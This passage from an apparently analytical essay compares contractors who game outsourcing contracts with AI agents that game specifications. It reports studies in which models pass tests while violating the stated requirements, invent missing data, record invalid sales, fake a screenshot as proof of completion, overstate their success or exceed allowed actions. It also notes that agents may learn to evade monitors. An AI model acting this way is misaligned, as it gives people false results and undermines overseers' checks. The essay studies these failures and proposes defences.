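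Dividing the work also limits what each supplier learns. *Modularization as a supplier opportunism safeguard in knowledge process offshoring relationships* (2014) surveyed 215 current and prospective buyers of market research, an industry in which a supplier may leak one client's knowledge to another. It concluded that modular and standardised work curbs such opportunism and makes buyers more efficient. However, the survey reflects buyers' views, and some respondents had not yet bought any market research. In the Indian research centres discussed earlier, modularising was associated with worse results on non-routine tasks, so a client may have to choose between protecting its knowledge and getting good work.

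The other obvious protection is a longer contract, but writing one takes time and expertise. *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs* (Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink, 2016) examines how a large European bank handled this trade-off in 210 software contracts. It points out that a contract with many provisions is not necessarily complete. For example, a contract could have fifty clauses about delivery dates but none about what happens when the requirements change.

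They therefore sorted provisions by purpose: protecting against misconduct, coordinating the work, or adapting to change. This explained the contracts better than counting provisions did. A project's uncertainty affected the length of its contract, but paying for time and materials instead of a fixed price cancelled out that effect. The study explains what went into the contracts and doesn't show which of them prevented trouble. But the payment result fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, because paying for time removes the reward for reaching a poorly defined endpoint, at the risk that the provider will work slowly.

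### How often AI agents game a specification

An AI agent can game a measure even though nobody pays it per case. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well on automatic checks, and this can also reward ways of scoring well without doing the task. Researchers call this "reward hacking" when it happens in training, and often use the same term for similar behaviour afterwards.

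Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after this kind of training. The later model in each pair gamed its specifications 32% to 170% more often. On average, gaming rose by 301% in programming tasks, which are common in this training, and by 43% in other tasks. This is roughly what we would expect from the multitask argument if training takes the place of pay.

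Measuring the behaviour is difficult because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by changing the automated tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written requirements, and telling models that the requirements come first. A model can pass these tests only by violating the requirements, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short, self-contained problems.

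Four of the settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used resemble office work. In the data-entry task, the file describing one job was empty, and the model had information that a check would look only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of the missing article. In the sales task, the model could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

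The agents often seem to understand that they are doing something the user doesn't want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when researchers asked OpenAI's o3 whether one of its plans for getting a high score matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Such behaviour occurred in 0.7% of attempts on one large collection of METR's tasks, but was more than 43 times as common on another, where o3 could see exactly how the scoring worked. The second collection may also have been harder, which could help explain the difference.

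METR pays people to attempt the same tasks, with a bonus for high scores, and knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

Other tests don't separate gaming from poor work so well. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming projects with visible tests that checked each feature separately, then ran withheld tests that combined the same features. Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the withheld ones. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models. In the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size.

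Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any gap between meeting a specification and serving its purpose as reward hacking. One agent was plainly gaming the specification when it produced a 2,900-line program that merely stored the expected answers. But a program whose parts work separately and fail together may just be badly designed. The carmaker's Indian engineers weren't gaming anything when they produced models that passed every automatic check but were useless.

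Results from 2026 vary a great deal between models:

- METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the length of task the model could complete half the time was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.
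- METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports from it that 16% of successful attempts at the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web application as proof that it had finished.
- OpenAI tests whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the company's figures as 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

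The last result is a large improvement, but OpenAI built the test around a kind of incident it already knew about, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave in situations nobody has thought to test.

Most of these rates come from tasks designed to be tempting or impossible, so a client shouldn't expect to see them in everyday work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a study in which the research group Transluce checked real programming sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. Even at that rate, an office with 800 disputes a month would have about 16 severe cases, though invoices may not tempt an agent in the same way.

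### Whether clearer instructions help

Telling an agent not to cheat has had very different effects in different experiments.

| Model and task | What the researchers added | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one of METR's research tasks | A request not to cheat | 80% | 80% |
| o3, the same task | A request to use only methods the designer probably intended | 80% | 95% |
| GPT-5, short contradictory problems | An instruction to stop and explain if a test is wrong | 92% | 1% |
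| GPT-5, contradictory tasks from real projects | A similar instruction | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-5, the same tasks from real projects | A way to end the task by flagging it for a person | 54% | 9% |
| o3, the same tasks from real projects | The same way out | 49% | 12% |

METR ran each version only 20 times, so the rise from 80% to 95% is a difference of three attempts and could easily be chance. Still, the first two rows suggest that a general appeal to good behaviour achieves little. METR also told o3 that its work would help researchers fighting Alzheimer's disease, but it cheated anyway in 14 of 20 attempts.

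The instructions that worked better told the model which source to trust when two conflicted, or how to report that the task was faulty. Without such instructions, a model told to finish the task and pass the tests has no acceptable way to stop. This can't be the whole explanation, because the option to flag a task reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in GPT-5, although the two had cheated about equally often without it.

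Specific prohibitions also help. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular shortcut, such as recording an invalid sale to reach the quota, gaming in the sales task fell almost to zero. But the researchers knew which shortcut they were testing for. A client who could list every shortcut could close the gaps in the specification instead, and would hardly need the list.

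### What fills the gaps for a model

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designing an AI system's goals is much like writing a contract, and that the stated goals will always be incomplete for similar reasons. Their main example, taken from other researchers, is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases, whereas a person hired on the same terms would walk around it.

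The person avoids the vase because her contract has implied terms. If she broke it, a court could make her pay for it, she could lose her job or her reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that to do the same, an AI system must predict what a community would consider wrong and treat that judgment as a reason not to act.

They wrote this in 2018, when AI systems lacked both abilities. The first now seems much less of a problem. Current language models can predict that people dislike having their vases broken, and o3 identified its own plan as contrary to the user's wishes. But o3 lacked the second ability, because it did not reliably follow the norm it had identified.

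| What restrains a contractor | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A claim against the company that supplies the agent | Nothing happens to the agent itself |
| Reputation and future work | Customers leave a developer whose models cheat | It can only affect later versions |
| Shared norms | Norms the model learned from text | Recognising a norm doesn't guarantee following it |
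| Guilt | Training that discourages violations | Results vary widely between models |

The analogy therefore explains why specifications have gaps better than it explains how to make up for them. Most of what keeps contractors honest depends on their having something to lose. An AI agent's developer has to build in that restraint, and a client can do little more than choose a model that has it and verify its work.

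METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A low measured rate of cheating is therefore more convincing when the tests are new to the model.

### Remedies and their limits

Stating the purpose of the work takes very little effort, and should help most when someone honestly misreads the specification or follows it to the letter. If the accounts office writes that a dispute is settled only when both sides agree on the amount, a contractor who had misunderstood will know what to do. A contractor who had understood the purpose all along will have one less excuse for ignoring it, but will still have the same incentive to ignore it.

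The best-supported remedy for AI agents is to let them report that they can't do something. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models in the data-entry task to skip anything they couldn't solve, Grok's gaming rate fell to 7% and every other model's fell below 3%. The same kind of option worked less well in their programming tasks. Suppose 40 of the office's 800 disputes can't be settled from the documents. If an agent behaved as GPT-5 did on the contradictory programming tasks, it would make up an answer in about 22 of the 40 disputes, or about 4 if it had the option to report them as unsolvable.

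A contractor needs more careful terms. If the office pays $5 for each case marked "cannot settle", the contractor will mark too many that way, but will hide unsettled cases if the office pays nothing for them. Paying for the time spent on these cases and checking a sample of them limits both problems.

The office can also show the recipient some of its acceptance cases and withhold others, as Zhao and colleagues did. This is better than withholding them all. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks, presumably because they could no longer check their own work. The withheld cases should require nothing that the specification doesn't already cover, and some should combine rules the recipient has seen only separately, such as an invoice in euros that also includes a delivery charge. If an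 agent gets 95% of the visible cases right but only 70% of the withheld ones, the visible score overstates its performance, whatever the reason.

Whoever does the work still needs to know what standard to meet. But the difference between METR's two task collections suggests that the specification should tell an agent what a good result is without describing exactly how the software will score it.

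Using several measures makes gaming harder if gaming one worsens another. Counting settled cases separately from closed ones would immediately reveal the 120 returns. The contractor could then reach its target by paying whatever the suppliers ask, so the office should also track the amount paid above the original orders. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument still applies to anything left unmeasured, such as how politely the contractor treats a scarce supplier. When something important can't be measured, weakening the incentives on everything else may work better than adding another target.

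A long relationship gives a contractor a reason to behave well even where nobody is measuring. Suppose the contractor receives $4,000 a month from the office and spends $2,400 on 160 hours of staff time at $15 an hour, leaving a profit of $1,600. Returning 120 invoices saves 18 hours, or $270 a month. If the contractor expects to keep the work for another two years, it stands to lose $38,400 in profit. Cheating for a month then pays only if the chance of being caught and dismissed is below about 0.7%. In the last month of the contract, it has no future profit to lose, so the office should check more closely.

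This calculation doesn't apply to an AI agent, which earns no profit and may not remember last month. It does apply to the company that sells the agent, but one accounts office is a tiny part of its business. Staying with the same model for a while benefits the office in a different way, because the office can build up a record of the shortcuts that model has taken and turn them into test cases for the next one.
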